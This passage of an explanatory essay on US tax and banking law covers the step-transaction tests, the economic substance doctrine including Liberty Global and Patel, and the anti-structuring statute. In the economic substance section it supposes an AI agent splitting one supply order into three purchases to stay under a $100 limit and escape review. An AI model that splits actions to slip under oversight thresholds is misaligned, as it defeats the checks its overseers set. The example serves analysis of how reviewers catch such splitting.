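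The judges had more difficulty with the binding commitment test, because the group had no duty to sell. They thought the test was meant for steps spread over several years, as in *Gordon*, whereas these were six months apart. They added that the group would lose its right to force a registration if it passed up an earlier chance, which made a prompt sale "extremely likely". As Grossberg points out, this replaces an obligation with a probability. Under the test's ordinary wording, the steps stay separate, as the Tax Court had held, so the same facts can lead to opposite tax results depending on which test is applied.

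The judges also thought the IRS's position unfair, calling it "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose law". The IRS would confirm in advance that a merger was tax-free only if the shareholders had no plan to sell more than about half of what they received. The group plainly had such a plan, yet the IRS insisted that the merger had been tax-free.

Five years later the Tax Court reached the opposite result on similar facts. In *Penrod* (1987), which Tax Notes reproduces, the president of McDonald's told Jack Penrod in February 1975 that he wanted to acquire the Penrod family's restaurants. The Penrods took McDonald's shares and sold about 90% of them within months. This time the IRS wanted to join the steps, and it lost because the judges found that the family had not meant to sell when it received the shares. That lack of intent distinguished the Penrods from the Garb-Stern group, and the dates and share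 certificates alone would not have shown it. The court drew the same distinction in *Estate of Christian* (1989), according to the law firm Wood LLP.

*McDonald's* also shows that taxpayers recast transactions to lower their taxes, which qualifies Judge Sutton's complaint in *Summa* that the IRS recasts them only to raise taxes. According to Wood LLP, NovaCare sought a refund of $31,976,787 by arguing that its own merger had really been a purchase, since the other company's shareholders had sold their stock. In *NovaCare, Inc* (2002), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims would not decide the case without a trial, because the parties disputed the facts that determined whether the steps should be joined.

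Judges are warier when a taxpayer argues that linked steps are one transaction. They reason that people who chose a form should be held to it, and some let taxpayers disown it only with strong proof or a showing of something like fraud or mutual mistake. The IRS has accepted that taxpayers may use the binding-commitment test to join steps, but generally not the looser tests. Grossberg thinks this misses the point of the doctrine, because a taxpayer who asks a court to join two steps is not denying that either took place.

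### Timing, documents and business reasons

Two of the tests depend on what people intended and whether they would have taken one step without another. Nobody can observe either directly, so judges rely on circumstantial evidence, most obviously the time between steps. A short gap is only weak evidence of a plan. Grossberg notes that courts have treated events five years apart as one transaction and events within 30 minutes of each other as separate.

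In *Heintz* (1955), the owners of a company wanted $8 million in cash for it, but the best offer they could find was $5.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in preferred shares. Both companies' boards had approved a merger by March 2, 1946. The owners separately contracted to sell their shares on March 4 and closed the sale on March 5, and the companies merged the next day. The Tax Court still held that the sale and the merger were separate. The owners had wanted to sell from the beginning, and the buyer had suggested the merger.

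Documents can reveal more. The insurer in *Security Industrial* had bought and liquidated rivals in the same way for over twenty years, and the judges remarked on its "well-documented paper trail". Incomplete documents can matter too. In *Linton* (2011), a couple put cash, securities and land into a company and gave interests in it to trusts for their four children, but left some of the papers undated. The IRS argued that they had really given the children the cash and property, and the trial judge agreed without a trial.

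The appeals court sent the case back. The steps were not interdependent, because putting family assets into a company was reasonable with or without a later gift. Under the end result test, the judges said that the couple had meant to give the children interests in the company and had done so. The IRS could just as naturally have said that the couple meant to give the children the money. The test has no rule for choosing between those descriptions, although the choice may decide the case.

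The best evidence for treating steps as separate transactions is an independent reason for each one, and an outsider's freedom to stop the series is nearly as good. The government lost *Klauer* on this ground in 2010. Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* reports that the Klauer family's manufacturing company had been acquiring land near Taos, New Mexico, since 1919, and that the Trust for Public Land, a conservation charity, expressed interest in it in 1999. Wood's *Don't Forget the Step Transaction Doctrine* describes their January 2001 option agreement, which allowed the charity to buy the land in phases. The company sold the land for less than market value, and the family claimed the difference as charitable gifts in 2001, 2002 and 2003.

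The IRS argued that the three sales were one transaction and disallowed the deductions. The U.S. Tax Court's *Klauer v. Comm'r* (2010) lists $158,079 and $175,237 in extra tax for William R. Klauer for the first two years alone. There was good evidence of a single plan, since one agreement between the same two parties covered every parcel. But the charity could exercise each option separately, and whether it did so would depend on money from Congress. The Land Trust Alliance's *Klauer v. Commissioner* (2018) gives this as the reason for the decision. Nobody was obliged to complete the later phases. The English judges in *Craven* had similarly distinguished a pre-ordained series from one that its planners merely hoped to complete.

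### No invented steps

Judges have limited how far a court can redescribe what happened by joining steps. A court may combine real steps or disregard pointless ones, but it generally may not reorder steps or add new ones to create a tax. The Tax Adviser traces this limit to *Grove*, a 1973 federal appeals court decision. Philip Grove had given shares in his company to a university, and the company later bought them back. The IRS wanted to tax him as if the company had bought the shares from him and he had then given the university the cash. The court refused because he had never received any cash. The IRS accepted the point in its 1978 ruling on gifts to charity.

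In *Esmark* (1988), Esmark wanted to dispose of an oil business. Mobil bought Esmark shares from the public and exchanged them with Esmark for the business. The IRS argued that Esmark had in effect sold the business to Mobil for cash and used the cash to buy back its own shares. The Tax Court answered that this version included steps that never took place. Mobil had owned the shares, if only briefly, with all the rights of an owner. The court accepted that the parties had followed an overall plan, designed partly to reduce tax, but held that a plan alone does not justify joining the steps. Whether such a plan must also have a purpose beyond saving tax is a question for the economic substance doctrine.

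In another case, the Tax Court required the IRS to offer "a logically plausible alternative explanation that accounts for ALL the results of the transaction". In *Esmark*, the IRS could explain where the business and the shares ended up only by adding a sale and a repurchase. Collapsing steps is safer than adding them, because everything left in the description did happen.

The limit is not absolute. To decide whether Clark's cash was a dividend, the majority in *Clark* treated the deal as if NL had first given him 425,000 shares and then bought back 125,000. Justice White objected in dissent that Clark had expressly refused such a deal. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, conceded that this hypothetical was somewhat artificial, but said that the agency's was too and that his at least took account of the merger. He thought Clark would have won even without the hypothetical. It also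 lowered Clark's tax, whereas the steps that judges rejected in *Grove* and *Esmark* would have raised the taxes of the taxpayers in those cases.

### Joining for one tax rule and not for another

Even when steps plainly belong to one plan, the IRS does not always treat them as one transaction. Its rulings on company takeovers show that it considers the purpose of the particular tax rule.

A company that buys another's assets records them at the price it paid, and a higher price means larger deductions later. If it buys the other company's shares instead, the recorded cost of the assets normally stays the same. To have the assets treated as newly purchased, it must make a formal election under section 338 of the tax code. Suppose it buys all the shares for cash and then merges the acquired company into itself. If the IRS treated the two steps as one transaction, it would be a purchase of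 assets, and the buyer would get the higher recorded cost without the election. In a 1990 ruling, the IRS therefore treated the steps as separate.

In Revenue Ruling 2001-46 the steps were nearly the same, but the buyer paid 70% of the price in its own shares and 30% in cash. Taken together, the steps were a tax-free reorganisation, in which the buyer takes over the old cost figures. The IRS treated them as one transaction because this result did not undermine section 338. The ruling also let companies combine in two steps without risking tax on both the acquired company and its shareholders.

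Seven years later, in Revenue Ruling 2008-25, the second step was a liquidation instead of a merger. The acquired company dissolved and its assets passed to the buyer. Because of that change, the joined steps would have been a purchase of assets, as in the 1990 ruling, rather than a reorganisation, so the IRS again treated them separately. The Tax Adviser observes that the economic results and legal relationships in the 2001 and 2008 rulings were similar, and that the difference in tax treatment came entirely from the form of the last step.

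The law on continuity of interest changed for a similar reason. In 1996 the New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report 885* recommended asking only whether the buyer had issued enough shares in the merger, and ignoring what the former owners did with them afterwards. Later Treasury regulations effectively overruled *McDonald's* and *Penrod* on this point. The three tests remain in use, but the tax rule's requirement is now clear enough that whether the merger was tax-free no longer depends on whether a restaurant owner had secretly decided to sell.

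### Should judges keep the three tests?

Judges disagree on how the tests relate. The Tax Court described the end result test as the most far-reaching in *Penrod*, but in *Superior Trading* (2011) it said this of the mutual interdependence test. The appeals court in *McDonald's* read the binding commitment test so broadly that it was hard to distinguish from mutual interdependence. Since meeting any one test may be enough, a party who wants the steps treated as one transaction has three chances to succeed.

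Joshua Rosenberg, whose 1988 article Grossberg discusses at length, argued that none of the tests has a sound conceptual basis. His strongest objection is to the end result test. People usually intend several things at once, so a court that joins every step someone already intended when taking the first can join almost anything. An AI agent working on a single task would present the same difficulty in an extreme form. Rosenberg would use contract law to decide what the transaction was, joining two exchanges only if they formed one contract. A court would then consider separately whether the taxpayer had been avoiding tax.

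Grossberg replies that much business rests on unwritten understandings. The Trues did not need a contract, because they would have been contracting with themselves. A rule based on enforceable promises would miss families and company groups, which can most easily carry out a long series of steps.

Other critics would keep the doctrine but limit the end result test. In 2004, Jeffrey Kwall and Kristina Maynard criticised *King Enterprises* because the judges had changed one party's tax because of another party's plan. They argued that a merger should not change the tax bill of a seller who neither knew nor should have known that the buyer would carry it out. They would require at least the affected party, and probably both, to have intended the result. They also pointed out that the government lost twice in that case, because King treated the deal as a reorganisation and deferred its tax, while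 Minute Maid treated it as a purchase and claimed the higher cost figures.

Jasper Cummings answered that the second problem has a simple solution. If the buyer had a plan, the buyer should report the deal as one transaction, and everyone else should report it the same way, whether or not they knew of the plan. This prevents inconsistent returns, but it does little for a seller who didn't know of the plan.

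Stephen Bowen went further in 1994 and proposed abolishing the end result test. He would join steps only if the parties were bound or economically compelled to take the later ones, for instance by a threatened foreclosure. Market forces and the prospect of a lower tax bill would not count as compulsion. His rule gives a doubtful answer in *McDonald's*, because nothing compelled Garb, Stern and Imerman to sell, yet they would never have agreed to the merger without the right to sell. The rule would also fail to join the steps of a two-step merger if the second still needed a shareholder vote.

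In *Penrod*, the Tax Court defended the end result test as flexible and said it bases tax on what really happened instead of on the forms people chose. The court acknowledged the argument that a test of intent makes planning harder. Outcomes may be less erratic than the wording of the tests suggests. Joshua Blank and Nancy Staudt examined every Supreme Court case since 1909 that involved an alleged corporate tax sham. They found that the decisions followed predictable patterns and that five factors controlled most of them. These factors included the use of several steps, the involvement of third parties, and differences between a company's accounts and its tax return.

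Grossberg would replace all three tests with two. For unrelated parties, a court would ask whether a reasonable outsider would conclude from their documents and dealings that both sides meant the steps to go together. For related parties, whose paperwork proves little, it would ask whether unrelated parties facing the same business constraints would have used the same steps. Judges would no longer have to guess at anyone's private intentions, and they could draw on the many contract cases about how to interpret outward conduct.

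The proposal still gives intent some role. If one side of a deal pays no tax and so does not care how the documents describe it, Grossberg would let the government move to the stricter test by proving, among other things, that the main purpose was to avoid tax. He would also hold taxpayers to a higher standard than the government. The Garb-Stern group's right to force a registration would be enough for the IRS to join the merger and the sale, but McDonald's would need a contractual duty to sell. He argues that this would stop the two sides of a deal from reporting it differently. The higher standard for taxpayers would also have reversed the result in *McDonald's* and restored the one-sided rule that the appeals judges had objected to.

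## The view that the whole plan needs substance of its own

When a court combines several steps, it taxes the resulting transaction, even if the taxpayer chose it purely to save tax. Under the economic substance doctrine, the court also asks whether the plan did anything besides save tax. If it did not, the taxpayer loses the tax benefit, even though every step was legally valid and met the words of the statute.

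### Evelyn Gregory's reorganization

The doctrine goes back to a sale of shares in 1928. Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the profit. If United Mortgage sold them, it would owe tax on the gain, and Gregory would owe a surtax when it paid her the money as a dividend.

A statute of that year offered a cheaper route, because shareholders paid no tax on shares they received under "a plan of reorganization". The statute counted a transfer of assets from one company to another as a reorganization if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards.

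The Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) describes a plan that began on September 18, when Gregory set up a Delaware company called Averill. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory. On September 24, after six days in which it had done no other business, Averill dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares to her. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, after subtracting part of the original cost of her United Mortgage shares.

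The tax authority treated the Monitor shares as a dividend from United Mortgage. The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the case first, sided with Gregory. It found that Averill was a real company and the transfers were real, and it thought such a detailed statute left little room for unstated conditions.

Judge Learned Hand reversed the Board in the Second Circuit's *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). He agreed that wanting to avoid tax did not by itself disqualify a transaction. But he wrote that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had exempted reorganizations so that people in business could combine or divide their companies without paying tax on profits still tied up in them, and it assumed they would have a business reason for doing so.

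The Supreme Court affirmed. Justice Sutherland asked whether Gregory's plan, apart from her motive, was "the thing which the statute intended". He concluded it was not, because nobody had reorganized any business. Averill's only function was to transfer some shares from United Mortgage to Gregory, its owner.

The tax authority had disregarded Averill, but Judge Hand did not. "All these steps were real", he wrote, and they had their usual legal effects. Their only defect was that they did not amount to what the statute meant by a reorganization. In its original form, then, the doctrine concerned the meaning of one statutory word and did not involve joining or removing steps. This is why both sides of the most recent dispute can cite *Gregory* in support.

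The reasoning also depends on an assumption about what tax Gregory would normally have owed. Polito (2014) argues that Hand, in *Helvering v. Gregory*, took full double taxation of company profits as the norm, with one tax on the company and another on the investor, and that Hand could not have justified a business-purpose requirement without that assumption. Any court that calls a tax benefit unintended must likewise first decide what the ordinary treatment is, and the statute may not specify it.

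### The test Congress wrote in 2010

Over the next 75 years, judges extended the idea well beyond reorganizations. In *Knetsch* (1960), the Supreme Court refused a deduction for interest because the taxpayer could gain nothing from the deal except the deduction. In *Frank Lyon* (1978), it accepted a sale and leaseback because the deal involved several genuine parties and had business and regulatory reasons.

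The appeals courts came to ask whether a transaction had an economic effect apart from tax and whether the taxpayer had a business purpose. According to the Tax Court's *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), some courts required both, others accepted either, and a third group treated them as factors to weigh.

Congress settled that disagreement in 2010 with section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine "is relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it meets both of these conditions:

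- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax effects.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it, again apart from those effects.

For individuals, the test covers only business and other income-producing activity. A "transaction" includes a series of transactions. Courts must decide whether the doctrine is relevant "in the same manner as if this subsection had never been enacted". Congress also imposed a penalty of 20% of the tax a person underpays by claiming a benefit from a transaction without economic substance.

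Congress passed the statute partly because a trial judge had suggested in *Coltec* (2004) that judges would violate the separation of powers if they used the doctrine against someone who had complied with the code. An appeals court set the judgment aside, but Congress worried that other judges might agree with the trial judge.

### How this differs from joining steps

Sancilio (2016) presents the economic substance doctrine and the step-transaction doctrine as two ways to put substance over form. Courts use the step-transaction tests to establish what the transaction was, and the economic substance test to decide whether that transaction meaningfully changed anyone's economic position.

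A plan can therefore pass under one doctrine and fail under the other. In *McDonald's*, the court applied the joining tests and treated the merger and later share sale as one transaction, which had economic substance because the restaurants changed hands. In *Knetsch*, the deal failed for lack of substance, and the court did not need to join it to anything else.

The consequences also differ. A court that finds no economic substance can refuse the tax benefit without working out what the taxpayer did instead, which it must do after joining steps.

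A court has to choose how much of a plan to test, and that choice can decide the case. Suppose a company reorganizes for good commercial reasons and adds one step whose only result is a tax deduction. The reorganization passes if the court tests it as a whole, because it has a real purpose and real effects, but the added step fails if the court tests it alone.

The Tax Adviser (2015) explains that the IRS considers together interconnected steps that share an objective, but separates out a tax-motivated step that the non-tax objective did not require. Otherwise, almost any pointless step could pass by being part of a large enough business deal.

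The same choice would arise in judging an AI agent, although these tax sources do not discuss agents. Nearly every trajectory has a real purpose as a whole, because somebody gave the agent a task. If an agent split one order of office supplies into three to keep each purchase under $100, a reviewer who asked only whether the whole task had a purpose would find nothing wrong. To catch the split, the reviewer would have to ask whether it achieved anything else, such as earlier delivery of the items needed first.

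### Project Soy

The unit of analysis was central to *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided by two votes to one on April 21, 2026. Liberty Global, Inc. was a US telecommunications company with a British parent, Liberty Global plc. The US company held 56.6% of Telenet Group Holding through a British subsidiary. Telenet Group Holding was a Belgian company that owned the operating business Telenet Group.

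The company wanted to use a gap between rules in the 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act. Under section 245A, a US company can deduct certain dividends from a foreign company in which it owns at least 10%. If the US company sells shares in that foreign company, the gain counts as a dividend up to the foreign company's earnings attributable to those shares. Larger earnings can therefore make more of the gain deductible.

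Another part of the Act normally prevents abuse of this deduction. It taxes US shareholders each year on much of what their foreign companies earn, which it calls global intangible low-taxed income, or GILTI. Earnings taxed this way cannot also support the deduction. But GILTI applies only to shareholders who own the foreign company on the last day of its tax year. An owner who sold earlier could escape GILTI on the year's earnings and still use them to support the deduction.

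Liberty Global therefore needed Telenet Group Holding to have very large earnings in 2018, and it needed to sell before December 31. Its tax staff and advisers worked through sixteen versions of a plan they called Project Soy. At the start, US tax law ignored Telenet Group as a separate company and treated its assets and debts as the holding company's own. The final plan had four steps, which the companies carried out over four days in December 2018:

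1. Telenet Group reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion under Belgian company law. This gave the holding company a claim against it for money.
2. The holding company took over a finance subsidiary from Telenet Group for $4. The subsidiary had lent money to Telenet Group, and for US tax purposes those loans now belonged to the holding company.
3. Telenet Group replaced some of its common stock with debt and debt-like preferred shares, then converted to a legal form that US tax law always treats as a separate corporation. Tax law treated the conversion as an exchange, in which the holding company gave the whole business to a new corporation and received shares and debt in return.
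4. Liberty Global's British subsidiary sold its stake in the holding company to Liberty Global plc for a $3.2 billion note, making a gain of $2.4 billion.

Loans between Telenet Group and its owner had not existed for US tax purposes while the two counted as one company. The conversion brought them into existence, so the planners called them "springing to life debt". The trial judge put the resulting earnings at $4.8 billion, and the dissenting appeals judge at $4.6 billion. A 56.6% share of either figure was more than the $2.4 billion gain, so Liberty Global could treat the whole gain as a dividend and deduct it. Because the sale took place on December 28, Liberty Global also claimed that it owed no GILTI on the earnings.

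Advisers had told Liberty Global's executives that the Treasury could close the gap with a rule issued as late as June 30, 2019 and applied to all of 2018, and the Treasury did so. The company complied at first. Its original return, filed in October 2019, reported almost $2 billion as GILTI and claimed a deduction of about $360 million. Two months later it filed an amended return with no GILTI and a deduction of $2.4 billion, arguing that the rule was invalid. It then sued for a refund of close to $110 million.

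It won at first, in 2022, when the trial judge held the rule invalid because the Treasury had not given the public notice and a chance to comment. The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine, and in 2023 the judge ruled for the government.

By then Liberty Global had admitted that none of the first three steps meaningfully changed its economic position or served a substantial non-tax purpose. It had also admitted that it probably would not have taken them without the sale in mind. The company had therefore conceded both of the statute's conditions, and its only remaining argument was that the doctrine was not relevant to Project Soy.

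### Why the majority took the whole project

Judge Murphy, writing for himself and Judge Moritz, rejected the argument that the doctrine cannot apply to someone who has complied with the tax code. Gregory had also complied with the terms of her statute. He agreed with the government that lawmakers presumably write tax rules for meaningful transactions. He accepted that Congress can give a benefit to a transaction with no economic point, as it had for the export companies in *Summa*. But nothing in the 2017 Act showed a similar intention, and Liberty Global did not argue on appeal that Congress had meant to allow its deduction.

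The company's other argument was that Congress had meant to leave alone the "basic business transactions" listed in a congressional committee report on section 7701(o). These included forming a corporation and choosing a business's legal form or financing, and Project Soy included steps of these kinds.

The majority replied that the court should examine Project Soy as a whole, and that the whole was nothing like a basic business transaction. The statute defines a transaction to include a series of transactions. These steps took place within four days and served a single tax purpose, and the company admitted that they probably would not have happened without the sale. Judge Murphy therefore did not need to decide whether the doctrine can reach a basic business transaction on its own.

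He also worried that if the company won, advisers would quickly learn to "inoculate" complex schemes by including an ordinary step in each. This practical objection seems right, because setting up a company or changing its legal form costs very little compared with a tax bill on $2.4 billion.

The majority used the whole project for only part of its analysis, however. It looked at all four steps to decide that the doctrine was relevant, but only the first three had failed the statute's two conditions, and the trial judge had disregarded only those three. The fourth step, the sale, still produced a taxable gain. If the court had disregarded the sale too, there would have been no gain to tax.

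Liberty Global argued on appeal that the doctrine must apply to all the steps or to none. The judges held that it had waived the argument by not raising it before the trial judge, so the decision leaves some doubt about whether a court may consider a large group of steps when deciding that the doctrine applies and a smaller group when applying the test. IRS practice suggests a possible defense of this approach, since the agency also separates pointless steps from a deal that had some other objective.

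### Judge Eid's dissent

Judge Eid began with the statute's text. Its two conditions apply only "in the case of any transaction to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and another clause sets out how to determine relevance. The trial judge had denied that relevance was a separate question, concluding "at the risk of tautology" that the doctrine applies when a transaction lacks economic substance. Judge Eid objected that this reading makes the word "relevant" superfluous.

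The majority called the issue a red herring and considered the doctrine relevant because Liberty Global had used the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend. Judge Eid thought this reasoning was no better. She wrote that if relevance depends on a general inquiry into legislative purpose, the government has "a blank check" to attack any transaction it dislikes.

Her objection has force because the tax code invites people to act for tax reasons. For example, Congress lets businesses transfer certain clean-energy tax credits, and Treasury regulations let many businesses choose how the tax system will classify them. These choices may have no business purpose and may not change anyone's economic position before tax. A court that applied the two conditions to all of them would deny tax benefits that Congress had granted.

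Judge Eid looked for a limit in what courts had done before 2010 and concluded that the doctrine is relevant only when the provision granting a benefit depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's economic motive. The benefit in *Gregory* depended on whether there had been a real reorganization, in *Knetsch* on whether there was a real debt, and in *Frank Lyon* on who really owned a building. Other courts had used the doctrine to decide whether a taxpayer had suffered a real loss. *Cottage Savings* was different because nobody denied that the loss was real.

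This test determines whether to examine the whole plan or each step. Judge Eid acknowledged that looking at the whole plan might be sensible when asking whether a result fits Congress's purpose. But she was asking whether particular provisions depend on economic reality, so she had to examine each step alongside the provisions that governed it.

The sale produced a real gain, as the government agreed. Under *Cottage Savings*, the date of the sale was the taxpayer's choice. Telenet Group's new legal form and its mix of shares and debt were choices that the tax rules allow without requiring a business reason.

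That left the earnings from step 3, which the government called artificial. Judge Eid pointed out that the government would have taxed the same earnings as GILTI if the sale had taken place on December 31, so it could not treat them as artificial because the sale took place on December 28. She added that the earnings reflected the value of an actual telecommunications business.

This is the best argument in the dissent, and the majority did not answer it directly. It could have answered that the label "artificial" was unnecessary. The trial judge had found that Congress linked the deduction to the GILTI rules so that a company could not escape the tax and also use the earnings for a deduction. On that reasoning, Project Soy would be objectionable even if every dollar of the earnings was genuine. But then the defect is in how the parts of the 2017 Act fit together, and the argument about economic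 substance becomes an argument about whether judges should repair the Act or, as Judge Eid thought, leave that to Congress.

Judge Eid's comparison with *Cottage Savings* is less convincing. Cottage Savings traded with other lenders, whereas in the first three steps of Project Soy related companies rearranged their claims on one another. Liberty Global admitted that its economic position did not meaningfully change. Judge Eid accepted that her test allows a court to ask whether earnings are real, so another judge could apply it and give more weight to Liberty Global's admission.

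### Patel and the meaning of "relevant"

Five months before the appeal decision, the Tax Court had already reached the same answer as Judge Eid on the threshold question. Its opinion in *Patel*, dated November 12, 2025, concerned Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon who set up two small insurance companies to insure his own businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums they paid. A small insurer could elect favorable tax treatment if its premiums did not exceed $1.2 million a year, a limit that later rose to $2.2 million. Patel's assistant once wrote to ask "what the max is" that the businesses could pay in premiums.

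Patel kept ordinary commercial insurance throughout, which cost about $68,000 to $106,000 a year. Over the same years, his businesses paid his own insurers just over $4.5 million. Those insurers paid 51% of their premiums into a pool, and much of that money came back within a year.

The court had ruled in 2024 that these arrangements were not insurance for tax purposes, so the Patels had already lost the deductions. They could still face an extra penalty if the arrangements also lacked economic substance. All the participating judges first agreed that section 7701(o) requires a separate finding that the economic substance doctrine is relevant, and they expressly disagreed with the trial judge in *Liberty Global*. They held the doctrine relevant because courts had often applied it to insurance arrangements in earlier cases. EY (2026) reports that the Patels' arrangements failed both of the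 statute's conditions.

*Patel* and the *Liberty Global* dissent establish relevance in slightly different ways. In *Patel*, the Tax Court asked whether judges had applied the doctrine to similar transactions before, while Judge Eid's dissent asked whether the benefit depends on economic reality. The Tax Court's method works well for a familiar kind of deal, such as insurance within a family of companies. It helps less with a plan that exploits a gap in a year-old statute, because no earlier case will look much like it.

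Judges also disagree about what the earlier cases show. In a 2001 decision about United Parcel Service, an appeals court upheld a restructuring of the company's parcel insurance business. Judge Eid cited the case as showing that the doctrine is not relevant to a choice between debt and equity. The Tax Court cited it as a case where the doctrine was relevant and the taxpayer passed the test. Congress told courts to determine relevance as they had before 2010, but courts had not treated it as a separate question then, and their opinions can support either reading.

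Lawyers have complained about the resulting uncertainty. Alston & Bird (2026) noted that the appeals court gave no test for relevance and created risk for anyone who plans by the literal wording of detailed tax rules. Davis Polk also found little guidance in the decision and saw tension with the Tax Court.

Liberty Global asked for a rehearing on June 5, 2026, and several industry groups supported it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce described the word "relevant" as a guardrail that the trial judge had openly discarded and the majority had discarded in practice. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* argued that many innocent economic decisions are partly about tax. That is true, but the company could name no substantial purpose other than tax for the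 first three steps of Project Soy.

On August 17, 2026, the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case. Three of its twelve active judges, Hartz, Tymkovich and Eid, voted to rehear it. In a second dissent, Judge Eid relied on *Patel* and said the majority's standard left so much to judges and the government that it did not give taxpayers clarity. The company could still petition the Supreme Court within 90 days of the order, or later if a justice allowed more time.

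Other cases are testing how far the doctrine reaches. In May 2026 the Tax Court followed *Patel* in another case about small insurance companies. Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that the business owner, Curtis Kadau, must pay penalties of 40% of his unpaid tax. According to Nelson Mullins, the IRS has since used the doctrine in *Harty v. Commissioner* to attack a series of installment sales, which the IRS says were designed to get the seller the proceeds promptly while putting off the tax.

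### The argument no court decided

The government had also argued that the step-transaction doctrine barred Liberty Global's refund. The trial judge did not reach that argument, and the majority did not need to. Judge Eid would have sent the case back for the trial judge to consider it.

The government would have had a strong case for joining the four steps. They were parts of one plan from the start, which is what the end result test requires. The company also admitted that it would probably not have taken the first three steps without the sale, which comes close to satisfying the mutual interdependence test.

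Joining the steps might not have been enough to defeat the deduction, though. Telenet Group did become a corporation, and tax law attached a gain to that event. A court could describe the combined transaction as a conversion followed by a sale, and the earnings that supported the deduction would remain. To remove them, the court would have to disregard the conversion on the ground that it served no purpose except to create those earnings. It would then be applying something close to the economic substance test.

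## The view that splitting to avoid a report is itself the offence

In *Liberty Global*, the judges disagreed about whether to examine four steps together or one at a time. A prosecutor who charges a depositor with structuring can avoid that question, because the crime is arranging deposits to evade a report. The prosecutor can treat the deposits as separate transactions, just as the bank recorded them.

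### The bank's duty and its gaps

The reporting duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress passed because criminals were increasingly using banks to move money. The statute let the Treasury demand reports from the bank and from "any other participant in the transaction". The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ratzlaf* that the Treasury put the duty on banks alone.

The bank aggregation rule catches some split transactions. The current text of the eCFR's *Aggregation* counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one bank, so a customer can't avoid a report simply by using different branches. But the rule only combines transactions that the bank knows involve the same person on the same business day.

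Those limits leave room for evasion. The U.S. Treasury's *Administrative Rulings* describes a customer who used cash to buy between $9,000 and $9,900 in cashier's checks every day. At $9,900 a day, such a customer could convert $49,500 in a working week without triggering a report. It can also be unclear who counts as the same person. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation* discusses someone who owned three companies with separate tax numbers and accounts but used one company's money to pay the others' expenses.

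The gap was even wider in 1980, when the instruction to add up a day's transactions appeared on the report form but not in the regulations. The Comptroller General, who audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1981 that the regulations did not specifically prohibit a customer from dividing a large transaction, and that the Treasury had known of flaws in them since 1975.

### How courts divided before 1986

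Prosecutors therefore relied on two general criminal statutes. One punishes anyone who conceals a material fact from a federal agency by a "trick, scheme, or device", and the other punishes anyone who causes another person to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves. Prosecutors argued that a customer who split a transaction had caused the bank not to inform the government.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this theory in *Tobon-Builes*. According to Leagle (1983), Oscar de J. Tobon-Builes was indicted on a single count of concealment. He had used about $185,200 in cash to buy some 21 cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000, under various names, some false. He argued that he could not have concealed anything because he had no duty to report. The judges upheld his conviction because he knew the banks had a duty to report and had divided his purchases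 to keep them from doing so.

The First Circuit disagreed in *Anzalone* (1985). On November 13, 1980, Anzalone bought three checks for $8,500 each from the Haymarket Cooperative Bank, one at its East Boston branch and two from different tellers at another branch. Over the next few weeks he bought nine more, totaling $75,000. All twelve went to a brokerage firm to pay for bonds for the wife and mother of a public official. The bank filed no reports. Prosecutors charged Anzalone but not the bank.

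The judges reversed his conviction because he did not have fair warning. Neither the statute nor the regulations prohibited a customer from dividing a transaction, and the Treasury had chosen not to make customers report. The judges wrote that if the government wanted to impose a duty on customers, it should "require so in plain language".

A concurring judge treated the dates differently. On November 13 the bank already had a duty to report, because the three purchases fell on one day, and a jury could find that Anzalone had acted artificially, hoping the bank would not notice. On the later dates he had only avoided creating a duty. The prosecutor had asked the jury "what's left of the law?" if a customer could turn one sum of cash into twelve purchases. The judge was not persuaded, and thought it wrong to jail someone for buying one $8,500 check on Monday and another on Tuesday instead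 of both on Monday.

Other courts also disagreed, so whether a customer had committed a felony could depend on where the bank was. A U.S. Department of Justice brief lists the Second, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits on the government's side and the First, Seventh, Eighth and Ninth against it. Even the Eleventh refused to punish a structured transaction in a 1986 case, *Denemark*.

### What section 5324 forbids

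Congress responded in October 1986 with section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code. The Senate committee behind it wanted to adopt the rule in *Tobon-Builes*, reverse *Anzalone*, *Denemark* and a similar Ninth Circuit case, and make structuring an offence "without regard to whether an individual transaction is, itself, reportable". That wording removed the concurring judge's distinction between hiding from a duty and avoiding one.

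The statute, in the Government Publishing Office's text of the US Code, makes it a crime to do any of the following for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements:

- cause or attempt to cause a bank to fail to file a required report;
- cause or attempt to cause a bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement;
- structure a transaction with one or more banks, help someone else to do so, or attempt either.

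Structuring can be charged even when the bank had no report to file, whereas the offence of causing a bank to miss a report requires that the bank had one to file. Structuring is therefore the natural charge for deposits of $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. Attempts also count, so a customer who divides $18,000 between two branches on one afternoon to escape the report commits the offence even if the bank notices, adds up the deposits and files.

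The ban also applies to other reporting and record-keeping rules, some with lower thresholds. For example, a bank must identify anyone who buys a cashier's check or money order with $3,000 or more in cash. The Treasury can also order banks and businesses in a particular area to report transactions above a figure it chooses. Separate subsections cover large cash payments to ordinary businesses and cash carried across the border.

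In the aggravated cases that raise the maximum prison term from five years to ten, the fine doubles as well.

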